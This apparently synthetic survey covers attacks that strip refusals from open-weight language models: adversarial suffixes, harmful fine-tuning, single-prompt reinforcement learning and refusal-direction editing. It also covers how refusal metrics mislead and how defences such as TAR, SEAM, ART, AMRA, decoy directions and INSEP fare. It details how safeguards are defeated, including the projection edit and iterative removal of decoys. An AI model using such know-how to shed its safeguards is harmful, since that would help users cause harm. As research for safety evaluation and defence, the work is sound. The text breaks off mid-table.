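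The search looks for text that makes the model likely to open with an agreement, such as "Sure, here is", which is a much easier target than a complete harmful answer. Qi and colleagues see this as another consequence of shallow safety training, because a model that opens with an agreement will often continue. In their tests, the method succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat on 36.5% of requests from one collection and 65.6% from another.

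A suffix affects only the requests that contain it, whereas a fine-tuned model complies with plainly worded requests. Someone who already has the weights usually has little reason to search for suffixes, because a small amount of training will change every later answer. Suffix search matters more for models available only through an API. Calculating the gradient requires the weights of some model, but Zou and colleagues found that the resulting text could also work on others, so an attacker could search with an open-weight model and send the suffix to a hosted one.

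### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Studies of fine-tuning attacks have used different models, data and judges, which makes it hard to tell whether some models resist these attacks better than others. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Six attacks trained the model on harmful data, two trained it on harmless data, and one altered the model's internal vectors while the model ran.

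The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which gives a refusal 0 and a specific, convincing harmful answer up to 1. This is stricter than a success rate because a vague or confused answer scores poorly even if the model didn't refuse. They then chose the highest-scoring setting that did not lower the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth.

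For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Among the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful requests framed like jailbreak prompts, scored highest on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. But ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82, and training only an adapter averaged 0.81, so an attacker would lose little by choosing a simpler method.

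Altering the internal vectors had a comparatively mild effect on the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models. Harmless training also raised harmfulness, with minimal loss of ability.

A lower score did not always mean a safer model. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but their refusal rates were nearly the same, at 12% and 10%. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

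Chat training has no consistent effect on how well a model withstands tampering. The chat-trained versions of Llama 3 scored higher after the attacks than the pretrained ones. At 8 billion parameters, both versions refused 10% of requests, but the chat model wrote slightly better answers. Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter chat model instead scored lower than the pretrained version, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.84, partly because it refused more often and partly because its answers were worse.

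In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer than smaller ones after adapter training on harmful data. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter model in its family, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. TamperBench doesn't include the largest open-weight models, which are several times bigger than either of these larger models.

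Hossain and colleagues discarded any attempt that damaged the model too much, which is why the altered models they report kept most of their ability. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A careless attacker could easily end up with a model like that, which complies but has lost much of its ability. The results still show that an attacker who can try 40 settings and test the outcome will probably find one that removes refusals without much damage.

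### Reinforcement learning with a single prompt

Fine-tuning on examples requires a set of harmful requests with answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't require the answers, because the model writes its own and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *GRP-Obliteration* that reinforcement learning could reliably remove refusals with one prompt and no example answer. They tested 15 models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, including gpt-oss, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, on five measures of safety and six of usefulness. The models largely kept their usefulness, and on average the method removed refusals more thoroughly than existing techniques. Some of the models reason before they answer, so the result isn't limited to the older kind of chat model in which Qi and colleagues studied shallow training.

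Training on a single prompt can still take a lot of computation, because the model has to write and learn from many answers. But if the result holds more widely, a shortage of harmful training data won't prevent anyone from removing a model's refusals.

### Training compared with editing the weights

Removing a refusal direction usually takes fewer computing resources than fine-tuning, because it needs no gradients. Full fine-tuning stores a gradient for every weight. At two bytes each, the gradients for gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 GB, more than three times the size of the model file. The most common training algorithms also store two running averages for each weight. Training a small adapter avoids most of this extra memory use.

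| | Removing a refusal direction | Fine-tuning on examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Harmful and harmless requests without answers; Arditi's team computed the direction from 128 of each | Requests with answers; 10 to 100 in the studies from 2023 |
| Computation | Running the model, with no gradients | Gradient steps; an hour on one processor in Yang and colleagues' study |
| Removing refusals | Works on many models, but some newer ones resist | Worked on all 21 models in TamperBench |
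| Adding knowledge | Not possible | Possible if the training data contain it |

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, expect attackers to try methods without gradients first because these methods are efficient. Editing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised its attack success rate from 13% to 85% on one set of harmful requests and from 7% to 97% on another. The researchers made 96 edited versions and counted a request as a success if any of them complied, so a single edited model would have a lower success rate.

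Editing adds no outside information about the subject of a request. The edited matrix W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W depends only on the old weights W and the refusal direction r, so the edit can't supply a fact that the model never learned. The optimisation-based edit that Young tested is more flexible but has the same limit, because it gives the model no new text to learn from.

Kuo and colleagues call fine-tuning the most expressive kind of attack, because it can move the weights towards almost any behaviour that someone has examples of. They point out that attackers often use it only to remove refusals, citing Lermen and colleagues (2023) among other evidence. When used only for that, training produces much the same result as editing the weights directly.

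The extra power of training matters when an attacker wants something the original model can't do. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that found open-weight models that had been fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

Training can also restore knowledge that a developer filtered out of the pretraining data. This takes much more than the hundred examples that remove a refusal, because the attacker has to find enough accurate material on the missing subject for the model to learn from. Someone who can find and judge such material has less need for a model's help.

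## What an altered model loses and what it can do

Removing a model's refusals leaves its scores on standard tests roughly unchanged if the edit is a good one, but it changes the model's behaviour more than the people who publish altered models often claim. How much an altered model can help someone do harm depends mostly on what the model could do before the edit, though critics often assume that any such model will be capable of helping.

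### Test scores before and after

Editing a model's weights affects how it processes every input, so it could damage abilities unrelated to refusing. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried four abliteration tools on 16 chat models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. The results for all 16 show only which tools ran on which models. Young compared scores before and after editing for three of the models, using three of the tools.

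Scores for general knowledge and common sense fell by at most 1.6 points. Mathematics scores varied much more. The table gives the percentage of school-level word problems that each model solved. Weidmann's tool, which the Financial Times used, searches through many possible edits, while the other two make a single pass.

| Model | Unaltered | Weidmann's tool | First single-pass tool | Second single-pass tool |
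|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The changes ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, both in Yi. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of the changes could be due to chance, but the 18.8-point loss is too large for that.

Mathematics may be sensitive to the edit because a word problem takes several steps, and one wrong step usually spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve a five-step problem about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the edit lowers its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve only 59%. The same loss would lower accuracy by only five percentage points on a question that needs one recalled fact.

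Young also suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share circuits. The other results for Yi count against this, since two tools edited the same model without lowering its score much. But the main results give refusal rates only for Weidmann's tool, so those two edits may have preserved more ability because they removed fewer refusals. Young made each edit only once.

Young's later comparison of older and newer models is better evidence, because it covers 42 edited models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming. The change in average score ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. The edit also reduced refusals of harmless requests in 41 of the 42 models.

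Removing more refusals doesn't necessarily do more damage. When Young corrected the refined single-direction edit of Gemma 4 31B for the way that model rescales its outputs, refusals fell by another 19.9 points, but the model's average score ended up 21.4 points below the original's, and its score on one programming test 53 points below. The optimisation-based edit removed almost all refusals from the same model while keeping its average score within the 4.2-point limit. Severe damage may therefore be due only to a bad choice of edit, and a developer can't count on it to protect anyone.

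Automated tools try to limit damage by keeping the edited model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original's. In Young's tests, first-token divergence had almost no correlation with the change in ability (−0.03), while divergence measured over whole answers had a moderate one (−0.48). An edited model can evidently start an answer normally and drift later.

Arditi's team found one fairly consistent loss in their edited models, a drop of roughly 1 to 5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Many of the test's questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so some of a model's caution about false claims may depend on the direction the team removed.

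### Changes on tasks the original never refused

Standard tests measure whether a model can find the right answer, so they can miss changes in its inclinations on questions with no clear right answer. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes by having models predict share prices.

The experiment used Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an altered version of each, both from the same uploader. All four models received the same analysts' briefings and debates about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, and predicted each week whether each share would rise or fall. Each model made five predictions per company per week for 18 weeks, which gives 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. Neither original model refused, so any difference between an original and its altered version is a side effect of the alteration.

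| Change after editing | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Predictions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

Both altered models made more optimistic forecasts than the originals (95% confidence intervals of 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen), but they were no better at predicting. The Warsaw market's main index rose 15.4% over the period, which favoured optimistic forecasts, and altered Gemma's advantage reversed in weeks when the market fell. A general loss of ability doesn't explain the added optimism well, because all four models kept to the required format, although altered Gemma became somewhat vaguer about what would change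 its forecast.

Removing the refusal direction also shifts the activations for harmless requests, so a side effect of this kind is plausible. But that shift doesn't explain why the effect would be optimism, or why stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two models.

The study is a draft by a single independent researcher, Fafuła, who registered three predictions in advance. Only the one about optimism held up as stated. The word counts are exploratory, because Fafuła chose the list of words after running the models. The study also had no comparison model with a random edit of the same size, so the optimism could come from losing the refusal direction, from weight edits in general or from that uploader's way of making them.

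Altered models can also differ from the originals by accident. The altered Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the instructions, so Fafuła had to discard the first results and rerun the model. In an earlier pilot, the original and altered models had been compressed with different software, and the main finding disappeared in the cleaner comparison. Some of the odd behaviour that users blame on abliteration may have causes like these.

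Some biases remain after a model's refusals are removed. Young cites Ko (2026), who found that bias about Taiwan, which varied with the script of the text, persisted after abliteration. The popular label "uncensored" is misleading if it suggests that an altered model has lost everything its developer trained into it.

### Complying with a request and succeeding at it

A model has to attempt a task before it can succeed, so

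success rate = share of tasks attempted × share of attempts that succeed

Removing refusals makes a model attempt more tasks but does little to improve how often its attempts succeed. Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of tasks and succeeds at 5% of those it attempts, so it completes 0.5% of the set. With the refusals gone, it would complete 5%. A stronger model that refuses just as often but succeeds at 60% of its attempts would go from 6% to 60%. The same edit adds 4.5 percentage points to the first model's completion rate and 54 to the second's, even though a count of refusals would show no difference between them.

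*Willing but Unable* (2026) shows how easily a model's willingness could be confused with its ability. The paper tests code-writing models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on requests to put security flaws into safe programs. The unaltered 14-billion-parameter model produced valid code 0% of the time, and the altered one 95% of the time on one dataset and 96.7% on the other. The original scored zero because it refused and wrote no code, so the increase isn't evidence of greater skill. Valid code also doesn't necessarily do what the user asked. According to Young, model size limited how often the altered models succeeded.

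Young also cites *Ablating Safety* by Isaac David and Arthur Gervais (2026), in which removing a refusal direction raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, while unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47. David and Gervais wrote 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, along with 20 general tasks and 10 requests for misuse. They removed the direction while the models ran, without changing the weights.

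The result is a good illustration but fairly weak evidence about altered models in general. The three models tested on the whole set have between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, so they may have lacked the skill to do much better. If the unsafe compliance rates are averages over those three models, they correspond to 3 and 14 answers out of 30. The two measures also use different requests, since one tests skill at legitimate work and the other tests willingness to help with misuse. Neither measures how useful the unsafe answers would have been.

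Other results from the same experiments show the difference between willingness and skill more clearly. David and Gervais trained small adapters on 240 examples of legitimate security work, adding harmless general examples in some versions. The version trained only on security work had a security score of 0.87 and unsafe compliance of 0.13. Removing a four-dimensional refusal subspace gave a security score of 0.51 and left unsafe compliance at its original level. A company that wants a better security assistant would evidently gain more from training on security work than from removing refusals.

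A larger model may already be good at a dangerous task. If only its refusals prevent it from helping, compliance and competence arrive together.

### Tampering with a model before releasing it

Developers have often judged an open-weight model's risk by how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, although Casper and colleagues consider tests under tampering necessary. In worst-case testing, the developer takes the attacker's part, alters its own model to be as dangerous as possible and measures the result. What it wants to know is

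worst case = the highest capability that any feasible attack can produce

No developer can try every attack, so a test gives a lower bound on the worst case.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker with good training software, relevant data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who still couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general tests.

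The researchers then trained the model for the two risks that most concerned them. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They did not publish the altered weights.

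Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so it matters which version a developer tests. On one set of written biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, but after the training it did better than the human experts. On tests with more innocent wording, the released model mostly answered, so its scores already reflected its ability. Even the specially trained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

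OpenAI tested whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the level it calls High, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3, a hosted model, to be below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two were about equal on average. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity.

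OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable and was clearly ahead on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. But on most tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the open-weight frontier.

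OpenAI did not give the rival models the same training, so its comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. This makes the conclusion about added risk more cautious. The difference in training also means the study can't show how dangerous the rivals would be in an attacker's hands.

The conclusion about High is harder to rely on over time, because an attacker can apply later methods to the same weights. The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods, and in biology they found that taking the most common of many answers brought no further gain. This suggests that they had come close to the limit of the methods they had in 2025. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio's involvement provides some outside evidence.

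A simpler version of the test would remove the model's refusals and measure what it can already do, without giving it specialist training. Young recommends using at least two different kinds of edit, because one can fail on a model that another alters easily. A search for one direction-based edit of a model with 22 to 32 billion parameters took a median of 18 minutes on a single data-centre processor, so computing time is hardly a reason to skip this test. It would miss any abilities that a well-funded attacker could add by training.

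### How measurements mislead

A keyword count, which looks for stock refusal phrases, can give a different result from a language-model judge even when both work as intended. Judges also differ, since some check whether an answer is a refusal and others check whether it is harmful.

| Answer to a harmful request | Keyword count | Judge of refusal | Judge of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain refusal in stock phrases | Refused | Refused | Safe |
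| A warning followed by a full answer | Refused | Answered | Harmful |
| A refusal in unusual words | Answered | Refused | Safe |
| Fluent instructions that don't work | Answered | Answered | Often harmful |
| Gibberish | Answered | Usually answered | Safe |

In Young's 2025 comparison, altered models answered 72.2% of 900 harmful prompts according to a keyword count, and 95.7% according to a classifier trained to recognise refusals. The two methods disagreed mostly on answers that included a warning but still responded to the request. On those figures, the keyword count considerably understated how effective the edits were.

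In the 2026 study, Young found that editing makes the two kinds of measurement disagree more. A keyword count of the whole answer and a judge, WildGuard, disagreed on about 8% of answers from unaltered models and about 28% from altered ones. Some of their agreement is luck, since two measures that both label most answers as refusals will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

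Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.73 for the unaltered models and 0.39 for the altered ones.

The result also depends on how much of the answer the keyword count covers. Over the first 100 tokens, the count's average refusal rate was within half a percentage point of the judge's, but on individual models the two differed by 7 points on average. Over whole answers, the count gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than the judge's, because long answers often contain warnings near the end. For eight altered models published by other people, the refusal rate was 22.9% by keyword count and 6.4% according to the judge.

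The judge may also be wrong. Xie and colleagues (2025), whom Young cites, compared automatic measures with human labels. Agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.37 for keywords, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models trained to judge refusals. Those figures don't come from altered models, and WildGuard hasn't been validated on such models.

A tool that uses keyword counts to choose an edit may select one that makes the model avoid stock refusal phrases over one that makes it answer. Testing the edited model on new requests with a different measure helps detect this.

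Gibberish can make an edit look better or worse than it is, depending on what is measured. Suppose two edits of the same model are each tested on 100 harmful requests. After the first edit, the model refuses 10 requests and gives harmful answers to 90. After the second, it refuses none, gives harmful answers to 50 and writes gibberish for the rest. The second edit looks more successful if we count refusals (0 against 10), but less successful if we count harmful answers (50 against 90). A reader who saw only its 50% success rate might conclude that half of the model's safeguards had survived, even though the model refused nothing.

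Counting incoherent answers separately prevents both mistakes. Young did this and found that at most 0.6% of answers from any of the 42 models were incoherent, so they had little effect on those results. Harsher edits could produce far more incoherent answers, as plain removal did in Marshall and colleagues' recurrent model.

A coherent answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. In the four larger pairs of models that Young tested, a second judge classified 75.1% of the altered models' non-refusals as harmful. The judges also often saw only the beginning of an answer, because about 66% of the non-refusals from all 42 models reached the limit of 512 tokens. Some of those answers might have become useless or turned into refusals if they had continued.

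Checking whether dangerous instructions work is difficult and risky. Researchers can instead train a model to refuse harmless questions with known answers, then get past the refusals and mark its answers. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) found that prompting attacks on such models cut accuracy by up to 92%. A good edit to the weights seems to do much less damage, but the same method could measure that loss directly.

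## Whether defences against weight tampering hold

Anyone who downloads a defended model can attack it for as long as they like, and its developer can't respond to what they try. The defence also has to leave the model useful. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that overwriting the weights with noise would make a model highly resistant to tampering but useless.

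Researchers have tried to make harmful training fail, to make models keep refusing even when the refusal direction is removed, to hide that direction, and to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Each approach has had some success against the attack it was designed to stop. Results against other attacks are often much worse, and for some defences nobody has reported results against other attacks.

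### Training against a simulated attacker

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) repeatedly attacks a model during training so that it learns to withstand such attacks. Tamirisa's team starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, either refusals or training that suppresses selected knowledge. At each step, TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, as an attacker would, and measures how well the safeguard survives. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would do less damage.

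In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) denotes the weights after a simulated attack, and the average is over different attacks. L_TR is high when the safeguard has failed. L_retain penalises lost ability by combining the loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's residual stream on that text and what it was before this training. The two λs set how much each goal counts.

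The simulated attack is itself a training run, so calculating exactly how its result depends on the original weights θ would take a lot of compute. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + Δ. Changing θ then changes the attacked weights by the same amount, so TAR can calculate the gradient on the attacked copy and apply it to the original. This is an approximation, because an attacker who starts from different weights will also take a different path.

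The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. To suppress weapons-related knowledge, the researchers first tried making the attacker's training loss as high as possible. Training made that loss very high for the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding high entropy in the attacked model worked better, and eventually stopped the simulated attacker throughout its run. Entropy is highest when a model gives every possible next token the same probability, so an attacked model with high entropy is useless for writing about the subject. When the safeguard is refusal, TAR instead rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

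The researchers tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks with different data and settings, and reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They had included some of these attacks because earlier versions of TAR failed against them. This is a sensible way to develop a defence, but it makes outside tests more informative than the original ones.

Those tests are less encouraging. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning for any method of this kind. They add that models which withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparisons because it was expensive and delicate, and cited two outside evaluations in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning. In TamperBench,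 each of the five defended models failed against at least one attack.

Defending a model against tampering can make it much less capable. Kuo and colleagues applied the defence TAR to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 47.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. It also refused 2.4% of harmless instructions, up from 0.1%.

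### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang proposed in 2025, lets harmful training proceed but tries to make it ruin the model. According to Kuo and colleagues, SEAM computes one gradient for harmful answers and another for ordinary ones, and trains the model to minimise their cosine similarity so that they point in opposing directions. It also trains the model away from harmful answers and towards refusals.

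Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of its loss is (1, 0) on harmful answers and (−0.8, 0.6) on ordinary ones, giving a cosine similarity of −0.8. An attacker who takes a step of 0.1 against the harmful gradient changes the weights by (−0.1, 0). This lowers the loss on harmful answers by about 0.1, as the attacker wanted, but raises the loss on ordinary answers by about 0.08. If the gradients stay opposed, each step makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

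SEAM and TAR both assume that the attacker trains the model. Editing out the refusal direction doesn't use gradients, so it doesn't trigger the damage that SEAM builds into the model, and TAR doesn't simulate this kind of attack.

### How weight edits affect TAR and SEAM

Kuo, Smith and Yadav ran their 96-edit test on versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each defence. The test counts a request as a success if any edited model complies. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, before and after editing.

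| Test requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 to 85 | 2 to 73 | 5 to 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 to 97 | 0 to 96 | 4 to 62 (or 68) |
| HarmBench | 7 to 97 | 1 to 93 | 29 to 33 (or 77) |

SEAM gave almost no protection against editing. TAR appears to do much better, but the paper's figures for it conflict. One table reports that the edits succeeded against TAR on 33% of HarmBench after all 96 had been tried, while another reports 77%. The higher figure is more plausible, because the second table also reports that five randomly chosen edits reached 52% on average, and trying more edits can't lower the rate. The AdvBench figures also differ, but only slightly.

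TAR's advantage on BeaverTails is also uncertain. In a separate experiment with the same base model but a different set-up and judge, Kuo and colleagues found that editing raised the success rate to 83% with TAR and 99% without it. On a Gemma model with about a billion parameters, the rates were 76% with TAR and 93% without it.

Someone who wants to share an altered model has to pick one edit. When a single edit was chosen using a separate set of requests, the attack success rate on BeaverTails was 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR. On HarmBench, it was 8% against SEAM and 40% against TAR. With five edits to choose from, the HarmBench rate against SEAM rose to 90%, so the 8% probably reflects a poor choice of edit.

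The separate experiment also included a fine-tuning attack, the kind TAR was built to resist. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. After this training, 50.4% of harmful requests succeeded with TAR, compared with 76.6% without any added defence.

These studies didn't try every kind of tampering. Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging a model with another, compressing it, and distillation, all of which can weaken a model's safety. They point out that nobody has studied these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

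### Training refusals to survive the loss of their direction

To defend against attackers who remove the refusal direction, developers can remove it themselves during training and teach the model to refuse without it. ReFAT, from Yu and colleagues (2025), and abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) both do this.

Kuo and colleagues proposed ART after finding that TAR and SEAM resist editing poorly. ART computes a refusal direction at every layer and picks the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It then calculates which changes to the edited weights would make those answers less likely, and applies those changes to the original weights. Another part of the loss trains the unedited model to keep refusing.

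On the small Gemma model, 200 steps of ART reduced the attack success rate after editing from 93% to 49%. When the attacker also supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, the rate fell from 96% to 67%. But ART also raised refusals of harmless instructions from 0% to 11%. Adding ART to a model that already had TAR instead reduced these refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

ART's protection doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of editing from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning worked about as well as on the undefended model (76.8% compared with 76.6%). Combining ART with TAR gave success rates of 67% for editing and 43% for fine-tuning. This was the best protection against both attacks in the experiment, but an attacker could still get harmful answers to most requests by editing the model.

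*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) lists ReFAT among the defences that keep a model refusing after the ordinary attack, but Brugere and colleagues found that it hardly helped. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score after removing the refusal direction was 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.80 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that removes several related directions worked better on the ReFAT model (0.60) than on the undefended one (0.20). Brugere's team trained ReFAT with its published settings, which may not suit every model, so the method could do better with other settings.

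### Disguising the direction

Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases (AMRA) and decoy directions both edit the weights of a finished model to try to make an attacker estimate the wrong direction. The attacker then removes something that refusal doesn't depend on.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, changes the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they write a small random vector, the alias, in place of each refusal direction. The alias alone would not trigger refusals in later layers, so the method, AMRA, also adjusts the matrices that read from the stream to keep their outputs roughly the same. This is meant to scramble the signal that the attacker looks for while preserving the model's normal behaviour.

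Truong measured refusal with a score that is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse. On Llama 3 8B, removing the refusal direction lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the AMRA defence and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. On Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without AMRA and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. AMRA helped much more on Gemma, but the attack still partly worked. AMRA also reduced Gemma's accuracy on mathematics problems from 56.2% to 33.6%, while Llama's fell by only 1.4 points.

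The attack success rates in the same study are less useful because they seem to describe the models before the attack. AMRA's rate was 1% on both models, but undefended Gemma's was only 2%, far too low for a model whose refusals had collapsed. Truong tested only ordinary removal of a single direction, so the results don't show how AMRA would perform against an attacker who removes several.

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal in place and add a larger, misleading one. They take over neurons in the MLPs that have little effect on the output. Each of these neurons reads an activation's component a along the refusal direction and writes a vector perpendicular to that direction, with length

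s × βa² × σ(βa)

where s and β are adjustable settings and σ is the logistic function, which goes from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for large positive ones. The decoy therefore grows quickly as a rises. If a harmful request had a component of 6.2 and a harmless one 1.2, the decoy would be over 26 times as long for the harmful request.

This distorts the difference in means. Suppose the two groups differ by 5 along the refusal direction r, and decoys add a difference of 20 in a perpendicular direction. The attacker computes (5, 20), whose cosine similarity with r is 5/√425, or about 0.24. If a later layer writes a refusal signal without a decoy, removing the attacker's direction eliminates only about 6% of that signal (0.24²). The researchers found that the decoys need to be at or before the layers that refusal depends on, and that placing them among those layers can disrupt refusals in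 some models.

The decoys reduced the success rate of ordinary removal to below 10% in six model families. On Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 85% to 1.8%. Weidmann's automated tool, given 200 attempts, reached 18%, compared with 88.7% without the decoys. Each optimisation run took about two minutes on one data-centre processor, although finding good settings takes several runs.

An attacker who suspects decoys can remove the first direction they find, estimate the direction again on the altered model, and repeat. Each round removes another decoy and may bring the attacker closer to the real signal. This raised the attack's highest success rate on Llama 3 8B to 65%. Against the best defence that requires training, the same attack reached 58%. The decoys therefore did only slightly worse than a method that takes much more compute, but neither stopped a persistent attacker.

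Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model and has no access to the original weights. Truong also warns that AMRA is useless once the unprotected weights are available. Both methods therefore best suit a developer about to release a model for the first time. They can't protect the many models people have already downloaded. A developer who publishes the pretrained model alongside the defended chat model also gives attackers another starting point.

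### Making harmful and harmless requests harder to separate

INSEP, by Brugere and colleagues, reduces the difference that the attacker is trying to measure. For each layer, it computes how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the refusal direction, relative to how much each group varies:

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the means along r were 6.2 and 1.2. If both variances are 1, the separability is 5²/2 = 12.5. Reducing the harmful mean from 6.2 to 2.2 lowers the separability to 1²/2 = 0.5. If each group follows a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the means would misclassify about 0.6% of requests before the change and 31% after it.

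Dividing by the variances prevents the model from lowering the measure by shrinking all its activations. Doubling the activations also leaves the measure unchanged, since the means become 12.4 and 2.4 and both variances become 4, which gives 10²/8 = 12.5 again.

The training loss is

λ_d × d(θ)/d(θ₀) + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P

where d is the average separability over the layers where it is highest, θ is the current adapter and θ₀ is the adapter before training. R is the loss on the original model's refusals and C is the loss on its normal answers to harmless requests. P is the loss on refusing after a compliant opening. Without these last three terms, the easiest way to reduce separability would be to destroy the information that refusals depend on. INSEP also recomputes the refusal direction at every step and trains on the requests that are currently easiest to tell apart, so it keeps adjusting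 to what an attacker would find.

To refuse only harmful requests, the defended model must still distinguish them from harmless ones. The hope is that removing a single estimated direction doesn't disrupt this ability. Kuo and colleagues suggest that good defences keep harmful and harmless requests clearly separate inside the model. This is compatible with INSEP's approach because they looked at activations after the model had begun its answer, while INSEP reduces separation along the attacker's direction at the end of the request.

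### Comparing seven defences

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The others were ReFAT, ART, AMRA and three general safety methods. They used five attacks, of which four edit the weights and one supplies a compliant opening. Harm alone would reward a defence that breaks the model, so they combined it with measures of usefulness:

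score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and acceptance of harmless requests) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept)

Directness is the share of answers that address the question. The table shows the results for the defences described above.

| Defence | Harm after removing the direction, Qwen2.5-7B | Harm after Weidmann's tool, Qwen2.5-7B | Directness, Qwen2.5-7B | Combined score, Qwen2.5-7B | Combined score, average over models |
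|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
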